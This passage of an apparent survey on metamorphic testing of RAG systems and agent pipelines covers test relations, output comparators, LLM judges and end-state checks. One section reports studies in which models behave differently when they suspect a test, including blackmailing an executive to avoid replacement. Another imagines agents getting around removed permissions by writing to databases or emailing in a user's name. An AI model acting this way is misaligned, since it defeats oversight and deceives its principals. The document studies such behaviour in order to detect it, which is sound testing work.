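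MetaRAG scores every fact, so it can show a user which statement is doubtful. Many other detectors give only one score for the whole answer, according to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026). But MetaRAG changes the answer rather than the input, and it treats the retrieved passages as true. If the purchasing pipeline retrieved a chair supplier's old price list, a memo that repeated the old prices would score 0.

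### Conversations with several turns

In a conversation, the meaning of a question can depend on earlier ones. *MORTAR* (Guo, Aleti and colleagues, 2024) tested how models handle this, using 500 dialogues in which one person asks another about a story. The paper's tool, Mortar, makes follow-up dialogues by shuffling, removing or repeating questions, or by combining these changes.

Suppose a user asks something about Alex and then "How old is he?" After shuffling, the second question may come right after one about Bob, so Mortar can't determine in advance whether the answer should stay the same. It has a language model rewrite the question for each dialogue so that it makes sense on its own, such as "How old is Alex?" and "How old is Bob?" If the two rewritten questions mean the same thing, the answers should be equivalent, and otherwise they should differ.

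On 141 questions that the researchers had labelled by hand, this check detected 76% of the changes in meaning, while asking the same language model directly whether the answer should stay the same detected only 4%. Even when the meaning has changed, requiring a different answer can cause a false alarm, because Alex and Bob may be the same age.

The revised version of the paper covers eight models. Six are open models from 2024 with at most about 9 billion parameters, and two are GPT-5-nano and GPT-5 from 2025. Newer models have since replaced all of them. With the questions in their original order, GPT-5 got 5.8% wrong. On the altered dialogues, Mortar reported a violation in 20.7% of its checks on GPT-5. False alarms account for some of the difference. Guo and colleagues reviewed 120 of Mortar's reports on the eight models and confirmed 75.8%. The most common false alarm was a correct answer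 that was much longer than the expected one.

Mortar found 51% more violations per dialogue than METAL, the better of two tools that Guo and colleagues adapted from tests of single questions. This is partly because Mortar made more checks, about 16 per dialogue compared with METAL's 12. The models also failed a larger share of Mortar's checks, 30.0% compared with 26.1% for METAL. The reviewers confirmed only 60.8% of METAL's reports as real errors, a smaller share than for Mortar.

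Two of Mortar's four relations compare the model's answer with the dataset's reference answer, so they need labels. Removing one of them reduced the number of violations by 53%. The other two compare the model's answers with each other, and a tester without labels would have to rely on relations of this kind.

### How little of the research tests whole systems

Zheng and colleagues found that 70 of the 93 studies in their survey test language models or systems built on them. Thirty-four studies, including 11 of those 70, use language models to help with the testing, for instance by proposing relations. They write that most work on testing language models examines single prompts or isolated outputs.

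The survey names only four studies of autonomous agents and three of multi-agent systems for particular fields. In one of those three, AutoMT, the agents write tests for self-driving cars and are not themselves the system under test. The survey may have missed some relevant work, since its database search required a term such as "metamorphic testing" in the title, abstract or keywords.

Testing the model alone misses many possible faults. Zheng and colleagues point out that a fault in a RAG system may lie in finding the wrong passages, combining them badly, cutting off text that doesn't fit or writing the answer. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) can help to separate such causes because it alters documents either before or after the system splits them into passages and compares which faults each method detects. Another study in the survey, by Oliveira and colleagues, made small changes to demographic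 details and found that RAG systems violated up to a third of the metamorphic relations. The retrieval step can introduce or amplify bias, which a test that gave the model a fixed set of passages would not have revealed.

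## Which relations should hold for an agentic pipeline?

A tester can change the request *q* given to a pipeline, as well as the documents *D* it reads, the list of tools *T* it can call, and the permissions and budget *P* that limit what it may do. One run takes (*q*, *D*, *T*, *P*) and produces a result, such as a memo, along with a trace and an end state. If the tester changes only one of these four inputs and the relation fails, the pipeline must have reacted to that change, unless the failure was due to chance.

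In the table, "same outcome" means an equivalent result and end state. The wording of the memo and the steps that led to it may differ.

| Part | Input relation | Output relation | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Paraphrase it | Same outcome | Every number, name and limit survives |
| Request | Reorder its constraints | Same outcome | The order doesn't express a priority |
| Request | Write "14 January 2027" as "2027-01-14" | Same outcome | The new form is unambiguous |
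| Material | Reorder the documents | Same outcome | No rule depends on the order of arrival |
| Material | Convert a PDF to plain text | Same outcome | The conversion loses no content |
| Material | Add an irrelevant document | Same outcome | It really has no bearing on the task |
| Tools | Reorder the tool list | Same outcome | The tools themselves stay the same |
| Tools | Give a tool a neutral new name | Same outcome | The instructions use the new name too |
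| Permissions | Remove one | No newly forbidden action | The tester knows which actions it covered |
| Budget | Lower the spending limit, but not below the winner's price | Same outcome | The limit serves only as a cut-off |

### Changing the request

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a benchmark for agents that do jobs such as booking meetings and flights, defines such a relation as a pair (φ, ψ). The function φ rewrites the task description, and ψ specifies how the end states of the original and rewritten tasks must be related, which usually means they must be equivalent. An agent that checks the calendar twice in one run and once in the other satisfies the relation if it books the same meeting in both.

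Gupta's list includes corrections made partway through a task. If a user asks for Tuesday and then changes it to Monday, the end state should be the same as if the user had asked for Monday from the start. This holds only if the correction arrives before the agent has done something irreversible, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

However, the benchmark compares the end states only indirectly. A checking function *v* decides whether each run reached its goal, and Gupta's formula requires only that the two verdicts agree. Somebody must therefore know the goal of every task in advance, and two runs that fail in different ways satisfy the formula. A tester without such a function has to compare the end states directly.

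Reordering statements is safe only if they don't depend on each other. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) states this condition for its tests of seven language models on 19 science problems. For example, swapping the two criteria in a purchasing request such as "choose the cheapest offer, and if two cost the same, the faster one" changes its meaning.

One of the paper's eight transformations is doubtful. It adds a contrast with a different scenario or a common misconception, and the added text may legitimately change the answer. The abstract lists it among the transformations that preserve meaning, but the methods section describes it as a control that doesn't strictly do so. Another transformation, identity, returns the problem unchanged, so it measures how much the answers vary by chance rather than their sensitivity to wording.

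### Changing the material

The order in which products are listed can affect which one an agent chooses. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports an experiment with three products at a time, in which five of six models were clearly less likely to choose the product listed first. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models a page with two rows of four products. All three favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top, so a tester should repeat the reordering test after every model update.

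An irrelevant document makes a better test if it resembles a relevant one. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes a task in which an agent must choose a supplier from eight quotes in random order. Two are superseded quotes with shorter delivery times, one is a draft with a lower price, and one belongs to another purchase. A tester could add such documents to the chair purchase one at a time. An agent that overlooks the word "draft" may choose that quote for its low price, but it is unlikely to be misled by the canteen menu. A harder test adds text that human readers can't see. Zheng and colleagues list hidden text among the changes that ASSURE, a tool for testing AI browser extensions, makes to web pages.

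### Changing the tools

The order of the tool list seems to matter less when one tool is clearly the right one. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reordered a list of 15 tools in several ways, and instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters still chose the right tool nearly 100% of the time, wherever it appeared in the list. By contrast, *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) offered models some tools that differed only in their names. In one task, four models chose the first tool in 79% to 96% of trials. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that order mattered most when the listings gave the agent no basis for choosing.

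If several tools can do the job, the tester should compare what the agent achieved and ignore which tool it called, since picking the first of two identical tools isn't an error. *BiasBusters* (2025) has a useful design for studying the choice itself. It gave models five interchangeable tools and ran each query five times, rotating the list so that every tool appeared once in every position.

Neutral renaming is less likely to affect the agent's behavior. In *Which Metadata Matters*, tool names had a statistically clear effect in only 6 of 29 comparisons. But a renaming isn't neutral if the new name adds information. For example, renaming "supplier_lookup" as "verified_supplier_lookup" gives the agent a reason to prefer that tool.

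### Removing permissions and cutting budgets

Suppose the purchasing agent may no longer set a request to "awaiting approval". Let *P* be the old set of permitted actions and *P*′ the new one. The follow-up trace must not contain any action from *P* \ *P*′, the actions that were permitted before but no longer are. The tester could check this on the follow-up run alone, but the source run is still useful because it shows whether the agent needed the permission. If the agent never used it, removing it tests very little.

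The source run also helps the tester spot workarounds. An agent without the right to change the status might write it straight into the database, or email the approver in the buyer's name. Neither action is on the list of newly forbidden ones, so the tester should look at every action in the follow-up run that changes something outside the pipeline and didn't occur in the source run. Asking a person for help is fine. The memo must also not claim that the request is awaiting approval.

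A budget can limit money or computing. If the agent may make only 10 tool calls instead of 40, its memo may reasonably be worse, so the tester can't require the same recommendation but can still require the agent to stay within the limit and report what it didn't check.

### Relations that require a change

Most of the relations in the table are invariance relations, and a pipeline that returns the same output for every input satisfies all of them. Invariance tests can also miss less extreme faults. For example, a pipeline that ignores delivery dates will pass every test that only changes how a delivery date is written.

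*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) combines two requirements. An agent's action should change in the expected direction when a decisive fact changes, and it should stay the same when an irrelevant cue changes. The study compared each action with a target fixed in advance, but a tester can apply both requirements by comparing runs with each other instead.

Merely requiring a different output is too weak, because a pipeline that chose at random would often satisfy it. The relation should specify the direction. These six do so for a purchase:

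- Withdraw the winning offer. The pipeline must recommend another supplier, or none if no other offer is acceptable.
- Lower the winner's price. The winner must stay the same, unless the rules exclude suspiciously low prices.
- Raise the price of a losing offer. That supplier must not become the winner.
- Lower the spending limit below the winner's price. The new recommendation must cost less than the old one, or there must be none.
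- Ask for suppliers that deliver within 7 days instead of 14. The new list must be a subset of the old one.
- Exchange the names of two suppliers everywhere, including in their delivery records. If one of them was the winner, the recommended name must change to the other.

The size of the change matters too. Allouah and colleagues offered shopping agents products that were identical except that one was cheaper. With a 1% discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper product in more than 63% of trials and GPT-4o in 25%, while a 10% discount led to far fewer mistakes. These models are long out of date, but a tester who tries only large price changes could miss the same weakness in a current model. The original test used a single run with a known answer. To turn it into a directional relation, the tester can start with identical products at the same price, see which one the agent buys, then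 make a different one cheaper and check that the agent switches to it.

### When a losing offer matters

Withdrawing a losing offer should not change the recommendation. This invariance relation works well alongside a test that withdraws the winning offer. That test catches a pipeline that always gives the same answer, while the invariance relation will often catch one that chooses erratically.

Choice theory has a similar principle, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and B to stay the same whatever other options are available (*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, 2026). People often violate it, for instance when someone adds a decoy that is clearly worse than one of the options. In a purchasing pipeline, the company's scoring rules determine whether a losing offer is allowed to affect the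 result.

Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues (2022), in *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders*, distinguish two ways of scoring. Absolute scoring gives each offer points without looking at the others, so the withdrawal of a loser can't change the winner. Relative scoring compares each offer with the best, worst or average one. A common formula for the price is

points = (lowest price ÷ price) × 60

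*Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation* (2015), by Monckton Chambers, a London barristers' chambers, works through an example of a tender scored this way. Adding one losing bid changes the winner, even though the two leading bids stay the same.

Schotanus and colleagues tested how often this happens using 303 Dutch tenders. When they added fictional losing bids, the winner changed in about one in five of the tenders without a minimum quality score. When they removed real losing bids, it changed in about one in 40 if the buyer used a curved relative formula. A pipeline that applied such a formula perfectly would therefore still sometimes violate the relation, and each reported violation would be a false alarm. The law can determine which kind of scoring applies. Portugal prohibits relative scoring in public procurement, while South Africa requires it for the price when public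 buyers weigh several criteria.

### Nine relations from AgentAssay

Bhardwaj (2026) proposes nine relations for agents, in four families, as part of *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing whether an agent has got worse after an update. The paper defines a metamorphic relation as a property of a pair of executions. If *x*′ = φ(*x*) is the follow-up input, then *R*(*A*(*x*), *A*(*x*′)) must hold for the agent *A*. Several of the nine relations don't fit this definition.

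In the table, σ changes the order, *V* is the verdict (pass, fail or inconclusive) on a series of runs, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are evaluators that return 1 if an output is acceptable. The paper gives no formula for three of the relations.

| Family | Relation | Formula | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Document order | facts(*A*(*x*)) = facts(*A*(σ(*x*))) | Yes |
| Permutation | Tool order | result(*A* with *T*) ≈ result(*A* with σ(*T*)) | Yes, if the tool list counts as input |
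| Perturbation | Difficulty | If *x*′ is harder than *x*, mean score(*A*(*x*′)) ≤ mean score(*A*(*x*)) | Yes, with repeated runs |
| Perturbation | Noise | If ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε, *V*(*A*, *x*′) = *V*(*A*, *x*) | Only with an evaluator |
| Composition | Pipeline consistency | If *E*₁(*x*, *A*₁(*x*)) = 1, *P*[*E*₂(*A*₁(*x*), *A*₂(*A*₁(*x*))) = 1] ≥ θ | No, one input and two evaluators |
| Composition | Substituting an equivalent agent | None | No, two systems and one input |
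| Oracle | Correct format | None | No, a single run |
| Oracle | Obeying stated constraints | None | No, a single run |
| Oracle | Idempotence | *A*(*A*(*x*)) ≈ *A*(*x*) | Yes |

A tester can check from a single run whether an output is valid JSON or whether a memo stays under 100 words. These checks are useful and easy to run, but they are ordinary assertions. The word limit can become part of a metamorphic relation if the tester halves it and requires the shorter memo to recommend the same supplier.

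Pipeline consistency requires that if the first agent's output is correct, the second agent's output is correct with a probability of at least θ. In the chair purchase, a correct table of offers should usually lead to a correct recommendation. Checking this requires an evaluator that can recognise a correct recommendation, and a company that had one would no longer have an oracle problem. Where labels exist, the check can help show which stage is at fault. Replacing one agent with an equivalent one changes the team but not the input.

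The noise relation compares two inputs, but its verdicts also depend on an evaluator. A small change to a text can also greatly change its meaning, as when an extra zero turns 400 chairs into 4,000.

Idempotence means that doing a job twice gives the same result as doing it once, so the test uses the source output as the follow-up input. Bhardwaj restricts this relation to certain tasks, such as cleaning data. If an agent has put all dates in a table into one format, a second pass should not change the table.

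Reordering the tool list is also one of Bhardwaj's seeded faults. An agent that satisfies the tool-order relation behaves the same after the reordering, so the tests have no change to detect. Bhardwaj's formula excludes seeded faults that have no effect. A tester who uses both lists has to exclude them too, or the test suite will seem less effective as the agent improves.

Four of the nine relations work without an evaluator: document order, tool order, difficulty and idempotence. A pipeline that always gave the same answer with the same score would satisfy all four. Anyone who adopts the list should therefore add directional relations like the six above.

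### Behaving the same in a test

Another relation is that an agent should take the same actions and refuse the same requests when the tester adds or removes a sign that the run is a test. Some developers explicitly want this. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) quotes Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, which includes "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". This relation also matters for all the others, because if an agent behaves differently when it notices a test, the results of any metamorphic test are weaker evidence of how it behaves in use.

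The sign must not change the task itself. For example, "This is a test order, do not ship it" includes an instruction not to ship, so an agent that ships nothing is obeying it.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured the effect of such a sign on 20 models. Each model played the leader of a country and rated its willingness to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios combined high and low values of five factors: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Every model rated every scenario ten times with the plain prompt and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start, for a total of 12,800 ratings.

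The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.72 to 7.29, a drop of 13.43 points (95% confidence interval 10.65 to 16.20). All 20 models gave lower ratings on average, with drops ranging from 5.41 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 26.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose average fell almost to zero. In the plain version, the probability of success had the largest effect on ratings in 17 models, but with the sentence added, the number of civilian victims had the largest effect in 12. A sign that the model is being tested may therefore also distort directional tests, since it can change how strongly the model reacts to each fact.

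The experiment compares two versions of the same input, as the relation requires, but the added sentence names human values as the standard, which a model could take as a hint about what to weigh. Chupilkin acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of "tested" from that of "alignment" or "human values". The models also only gave ratings, with no tools and nothing to change.

The wording of the sign seems to matter. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) gave 35 models harmful requests in different framings, and 21 of the 140 effects were statistically significant. Calling a request hypothetical made some models up to 30 percentage points more likely to comply, while calling it real or graded lowered compliance by 5 to 6 points. A tester should therefore try several signs, as well as an unrelated sentence of similar length to check the effect of adding any text at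 all.

For agents that act, the evidence is weaker. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, models managed a fictional company's email and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test, according to figures quoted by thezvi in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, found a smaller gap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Both studies grouped the runs by what the model suspected, so whatever made it suspicious may also have made it more careful. A metamorphic test avoids this problem because the tester decides which runs contain the sign.

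An agent may still detect that a run is a test after an obvious sign has been deleted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined distinguish internally between evaluation and ordinary use. The test therefore also needs a realistic source input, with plausible names, addresses and dates.

### Six offers and three agents

*Flowr* (2026) describes a system for supermarket chains in which one agent weighs suppliers' quality, reliability and prices, and a person approves the orders. Suppose the company from the introduction divides the work of buying chairs among three agents. The reader agent puts the six offers into a table. The analyst agent looks up the suppliers' delivery records, scores each offer and picks the one with the highest score. The writer agent drafts the memo and sets the request to "awaiting approval".

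The purchasing rules allow up to 60 points for price and up to 40 for quality, meaning the delivery record and the warranty. The price points come from a fixed scale: 60 points for €60 a chair, and half a point less for every euro above that. The quality points are a matter of judgement, so nobody can say in advance what the totals should be. But the rules score every offer on its own, and the order of arrival plays no role. The tester can therefore use these eight relations:

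| Change | What must hold | Where a violation may show first |
|---|---|---|
| Write the delivery deadline in another date format | Same supplier | Reader's table |
| Reverse the order of the offers | Same supplier | Reader's table |
| Add a superseded quote with faster delivery | Same supplier | Reader's table |
| Reorder the analyst's tools | Same delivery records, same supplier | Analyst's tool calls |
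| Withdraw the winning offer | Another supplier, or none | Analyst's points |
| Withdraw a losing offer | Same supplier | Analyst's points |
| Remove the right to change the status | Status unchanged, and no claim to the contrary | Writer's tool calls |
| Mention that the purchase is part of a system test | Same supplier, same lookups, same status | Any agent's trace |

The pipeline recommends Alder. The tester then removes Cedar's losing offer and runs the pipeline again, and it recommends Birch. The tester repeats both runs several times and keeps getting the same two answers, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

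Next, the tester compares the runs stage by stage. The reader's two tables match except for the missing Cedar row. The analyst found the same delivery records and gave the same quality points in both runs. But the price points for Alder rose from 36 to 48 and those for Birch from 45 to 60, although neither price had changed. The trace shows that the analyst had used the relative formula, dividing the lowest price by each price and multiplying by 60. Without Cedar, the lowest price was €80 instead of €60.

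| Offer | Price per chair | Quality points | Total with Cedar | Total without Cedar | Total under the company's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | €100 | 38 | 74 | 86 | 78 |
| Birch | €80 | 27 | 72 | 87 | 77 |
| Cedar | €60 | 10 | 70 | – | 70 |

The other three offers cost more than €100 a chair and are far behind in every version. Under the company's rules Alder should win with or without Cedar, so the original recommendation was right even though the analyst had calculated it wrongly. An experienced buyer who checked only the first memo would probably have approved it. The tester needed the trace and the purchasing rules, as well as the violation, to tell which recommendation was wrong and whether the formula was to blame. If the rules had prescribed the relative formula, both memos would have been correct and the relation would have been wrong.

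The analyst's instructions specify "up to 60 points for price" but omit the scale. The company moves the price calculation into ordinary code, where a conventional test can check it against the rules, and leaves the quality points to the agent. The tester then repeats both runs, and the pipeline recommends Alder both times.

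## How can two runs be compared when outputs are text, actions and changed records?

After the tester reverses the order of the six chair offers, the memos from both runs must recommend the same supplier. The comparator is the procedure that checks whether they do. It can miss a real difference or report a difference between equivalent outputs. Under an invariance relation, the first mistake hides a violation and the second raises a false alarm. When a relation requires a change, each mistake has the opposite effect. For example, if the tester withdraws the winning offer and the comparator overlooks the new supplier's name, it reports a violation even though the pipeline switched suppliers correctly.

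### Matching extracted fields

The simplest comparator reduces each output to a few fields and requires those fields to be equal across the two runs. For the chair purchase, these could be the supplier, the total price, the number of chairs and the status of the request. The pipeline can output the fields in a fixed format, or a language model can extract them from the memo. Code then converts the fields to a standard form, so that "€40,000" and "40 000 EUR" become the same number, before comparing them.

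Comparing extracted fields reliably detects a changed decision if the extraction is right, but it misses changes outside those fields. For example, it would not detect an invented ten-year warranty in the second run's memo if no field covers warranties.

Matching raw text instead of extracted values causes false alarms. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes one in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. A customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the benchmark failed the run because its developers had wrongly required the reply to contain the text "1628". A metamorphic test needs no expected text, but a tester who searches two replies for identical strings will still get a false alarm when one contains "$708" and the other "708 dollars".

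### Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v* measures how similar the directions are:

cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (√Σ *u*ᵢ² · √Σ *v*ᵢ²)

The comparator treats two texts as equivalent if their cosine similarity reaches a threshold, such as 0.8. De Zarzà and colleagues used cosine similarity in their tests with reworded science problems.

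A very simple embedding, which only counts how often each word occurs, shows what can go wrong:

| Sentence | Decision | Cosine with the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The company should accept the offer from Alder. | Accept | 1 |
| The company should not accept the offer from Alder. | Reject | 0.95 |
| Award the contract to Alder. | Accept | 0.42 |

The first sentence contains "the" twice and six other words once, so its vector has length √10. Adding "not" makes the length √11 and leaves the numerator at 10, which gives 10/√110 = 0.95. The third sentence shares only "the" and "Alder" with the first, which gives 3/√50 = 0.42. With a threshold of 0.8, the comparator accepts the reversed decision and rejects the paraphrase. No threshold gets both right, because the reversed decision scores higher than the paraphrase. A threshold of 0.4 accepts both, and one of 0.96 rejects both.

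Real embedding models recognise synonyms and do much better on paraphrases, but they can make the same mistake. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine models gave the negation the higher score, one of them by 0.94 to 0.82. Among sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, however, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation in 77% of cases.

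A single "not" may lower cosine similarity even less in a long text. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its negation, but 0.96 with a version that harmlessly changed "may be" to "may very well be".

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed check meant to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed in meaning. It missed all 56 such changes. In one, "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug", and the two scored 0.96 for similarity, while only scores below 0.60 triggered an alarm.

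Frias also found that such tests can make embeddings look worse than they are. People usually change one word to reverse a sentence's meaning but nearly all of them to paraphrase it, so the comparison mostly measures shared wording. The two best of nine configurations ranked a paraphrase above a reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons when both shared the same number of words with the original, but a tester can't control how many words two memos share.

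### Moving the threshold

Suppose a tester has 100 pairs of memos, and people have decided that 60 pairs agree in substance and 40 don't. The numbers in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Lowest cosine accepted as equivalent | Missed differences (of 40) | False alarms (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 30 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 33 |

Raising the threshold catches more real differences but also flags more equivalent pairs as different. The best setting depends on how the harm from a missed difference compares with the effort of dismissing a false alarm. If a wrong supplier costs the company thousands of euros and a buyer can dismiss a false alarm in two minutes, a high threshold makes sense.

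A threshold that works for one embedding model may fail for another. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, applied a threshold of 0.8 to the same 1,379 sentence pairs with six models. The share of pairs that passed ranged from 17.5% to 84.5% depending on the model, while people considered 24.5% that similar. Tacheny then fitted an increasing function for each model to convert its cosines into human ratings. After this step, between 79% and 86% of the pairs that passed at 0.8 were truly similar, compared with 29% to 73% before. But an increasing function never changes the order of two scores, so a reversal that scored higher than a paraphrase still does.

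### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The tester runs the model in both directions and treats the texts as equivalent only if each entails the other. "The company should accept the offer from Alder" and "Award the contract to Alder" should count as equivalent, while adding "not" to one of them should produce a contradiction.

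Checking entailment in both directions also shows which text contains more information. "Choose Alder, which delivers in three weeks" entails "Choose Alder", but not the other way round. Requiring entailment in both directions is too strict for whole memos, because a warranty may be mentioned in one and not the other. Extracting the recommendation from each memo and comparing only those sentences is more useful.

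In principle, an entailment model solves the problem with "not", but the evidence that it does so in practice is weak. Frias used one in place of the cosine check and measured how often it ranked a faithful rewrite above an altered version. It did so 83% of the time on one set of texts but only 53% of the time, about the same as guessing, on a separately written set. The second set had only 40 pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for its result runs from 36% to 71%, so the model may still have been somewhat useful.

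### A language model as judge

A tester can also give both outputs to a language model and ask whether they satisfy the relation. The model can read long memos and traces, and the tester can tell it which differences matter.

An LLM judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench and had GPT-4.1-mini judge each transcript twice. The two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time, but the judge agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2% of conversations. That scoring compares the final records and required actions with a reference. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed.

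Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations. In 11 of them, the agent had changed records when it should have refused, for example by cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. The judge passed all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model that OpenAI has since replaced, still passed 6. When Im added the policy document to its prompt, it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered fully correct.

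Other studies also found many errors in language models' judgments. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), judges misclassified 9% to 24% of runs by agents that operate phones. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model auditor the tested agent's source code, policy, database and tool calls. The auditor classified 150 failures as real faults of the agent, but the researchers confirmed only 86 of them when they checked by hand.

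Some poor results come from the software around the judge. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers found 23 defects. But the judge often detected problems of this kind, writing 114 notes about mishandled confirmations or shopping carts in a larger set of 220 conversations. The judge's form had no category for these problems, so 113 of the notes ended up under "brand voice". The developers also hadn't connected the form to the gate.

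Judges do much better when they get specific questions. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge that worked through detailed criteria agreed with a human on 96% of 941 decisions. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) also reports very high agreement for a judge that received notes on what a correct run must achieve. Writing such notes requires knowing the right result, which is often impossible in metamorphic testing. But instead of asking "Are these memos equivalent?", a tester can ask "Which supplier does this memo recommend?" about each memo separately and compare the answers with code.

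Most of these judges graded one run at a time. According to *BabelJudge* (2026), judges that compare two traces may also favour one because of its length or its position in the prompt, and may overlook calls to nonexistent tools or calls with wrong arguments. Asking the judge again with the traces swapped exposes the effect of position but not the other errors.

### Comparing end states

Gupta defines relations by end states, which suit agents because many different sequences of actions can lead to the same booking. To compare two runs, the tester starts both from identical copies of the database, lists the records each run changed, removes fields that may legitimately differ, such as timestamps and generated order numbers, and requires the rest to match. The list should also include effects outside the database, such as emails sent.

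Even a crude check can be useful. Im tested only whether the agent changed any records and whether it should have. This check caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed 2 of the 55 fully correct conversations. But it missed 25 cases in which a change was due and the agent made it with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Im took the expected behaviour from the benchmark. In a metamorphic test, the source run can replace the benchmark, because if the agent cancels a booking in one run and refuses in the other, at least one run is wrong.

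End states don't show how the agent reached them. An agent can skip an authorisation check and still leave correct records if the person was authorised. *Soteria* (2026) gives a similar example from τ²-bench, in which an agent cancelled two reservations without first checking, as required, that the customer hadn't already flown. The benchmark gave it full credit because the final database was as expected.

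Agents often skip required lookups even when they achieve the right outcome. *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that, in runs with the right outcome, a standard agent had skipped a required lookup for 25.4% of the changes it made in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the retail tasks. These figures depend on which lookups the researchers' automatically generated rules required.

### How often the final database hides a violation

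Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTest*, measured how many violations a check of the end state would miss. Their tool, also called AgenTest, looks for violations of business rules, including rules that nobody has written down. It works in four steps:

1. **Find the rules.** A language model extracts them from the agent's instructions and tool definitions. It also proposes rules from general knowledge, such as that customers may change only their own bookings. AgenTest removes duplicates and rules that refer to something the agent's data doesn't contain.
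2. **Split them into scenarios.** Each scenario has the form Given–When–Then. For example, given that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, when they ask to cancel, then the agent may cancel.
3. **Run the agent.** AgenTest sets up a database in which the "Given" part is true, and a simulated customer makes the request. The customer is sometimes difficult, for instance by agreeing to a change before the agent has listed the details.
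4. **Check the trace and the records.** Code checks the arguments, the order of calls and the changed records. A language model judges what was said and must support its verdict with quotations from the trace.

Human reviewers judged 88% of the 551 scenario rules the tool produced to be correct. Quan and colleagues tested the three τ²-bench agents for airline, retail and telecom customers with two underlying models. They confirmed violations by hand and counted each violated rule as one bug, however often the agent broke it.

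| Method | Bugs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Bugs with Qwen-3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench's own tasks | 5 | 8 |
| IntellAgent | 20 | 41 |
| MANTRA | 6 | 12 |
| These three together | 26 | 49 |
| AgenTest | 89 | 121 |

IntellAgent and MANTRA also generate tests from written policies, but IntellAgent could not test the telecom agent. AgenTest ran 1,512 tests per model, compared with τ²-bench's 278 tasks, but it still did better at equal effort. A random sample of 278 AgenTest runs found about 20 bugs with DeepSeek and 28 with Qwen. With cooperative customers instead of difficult ones, AgenTest found only 6 of the 89 DeepSeek bugs.

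It also missed 20 and 25 bugs that the other methods found, mostly in long conversations with several goals. In 45 of the 89 DeepSeek bugs, the agent broke rules it had never received. Quan and colleagues count these as defects of the whole system, which may need to be fixed in the instructions or tools.

The final database alone would not have revealed the violation in 60% of the DeepSeek runs with a bug and 59% of the Qwen runs with a bug. These totals include 42% and 37% in which the agent left the database unchanged, and 18% and 22% in which it wrote records that a run without any violation could also have produced. Such records can still be wrong. In the paper's opening example, Alice asks the airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation, and the agent does so and charges Bob's credit card. The result looks normal because Bob could have asked for the bag himself.

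AgenTest checks each run against a rule and doesn't compare runs. But a tester can turn the example into a metamorphic relation by running the request once with Bob as the customer and once with Alice. The reservation must stay unchanged in Alice's run, so in this relation it is a violation if both runs end in the same state.

### Comparing traces

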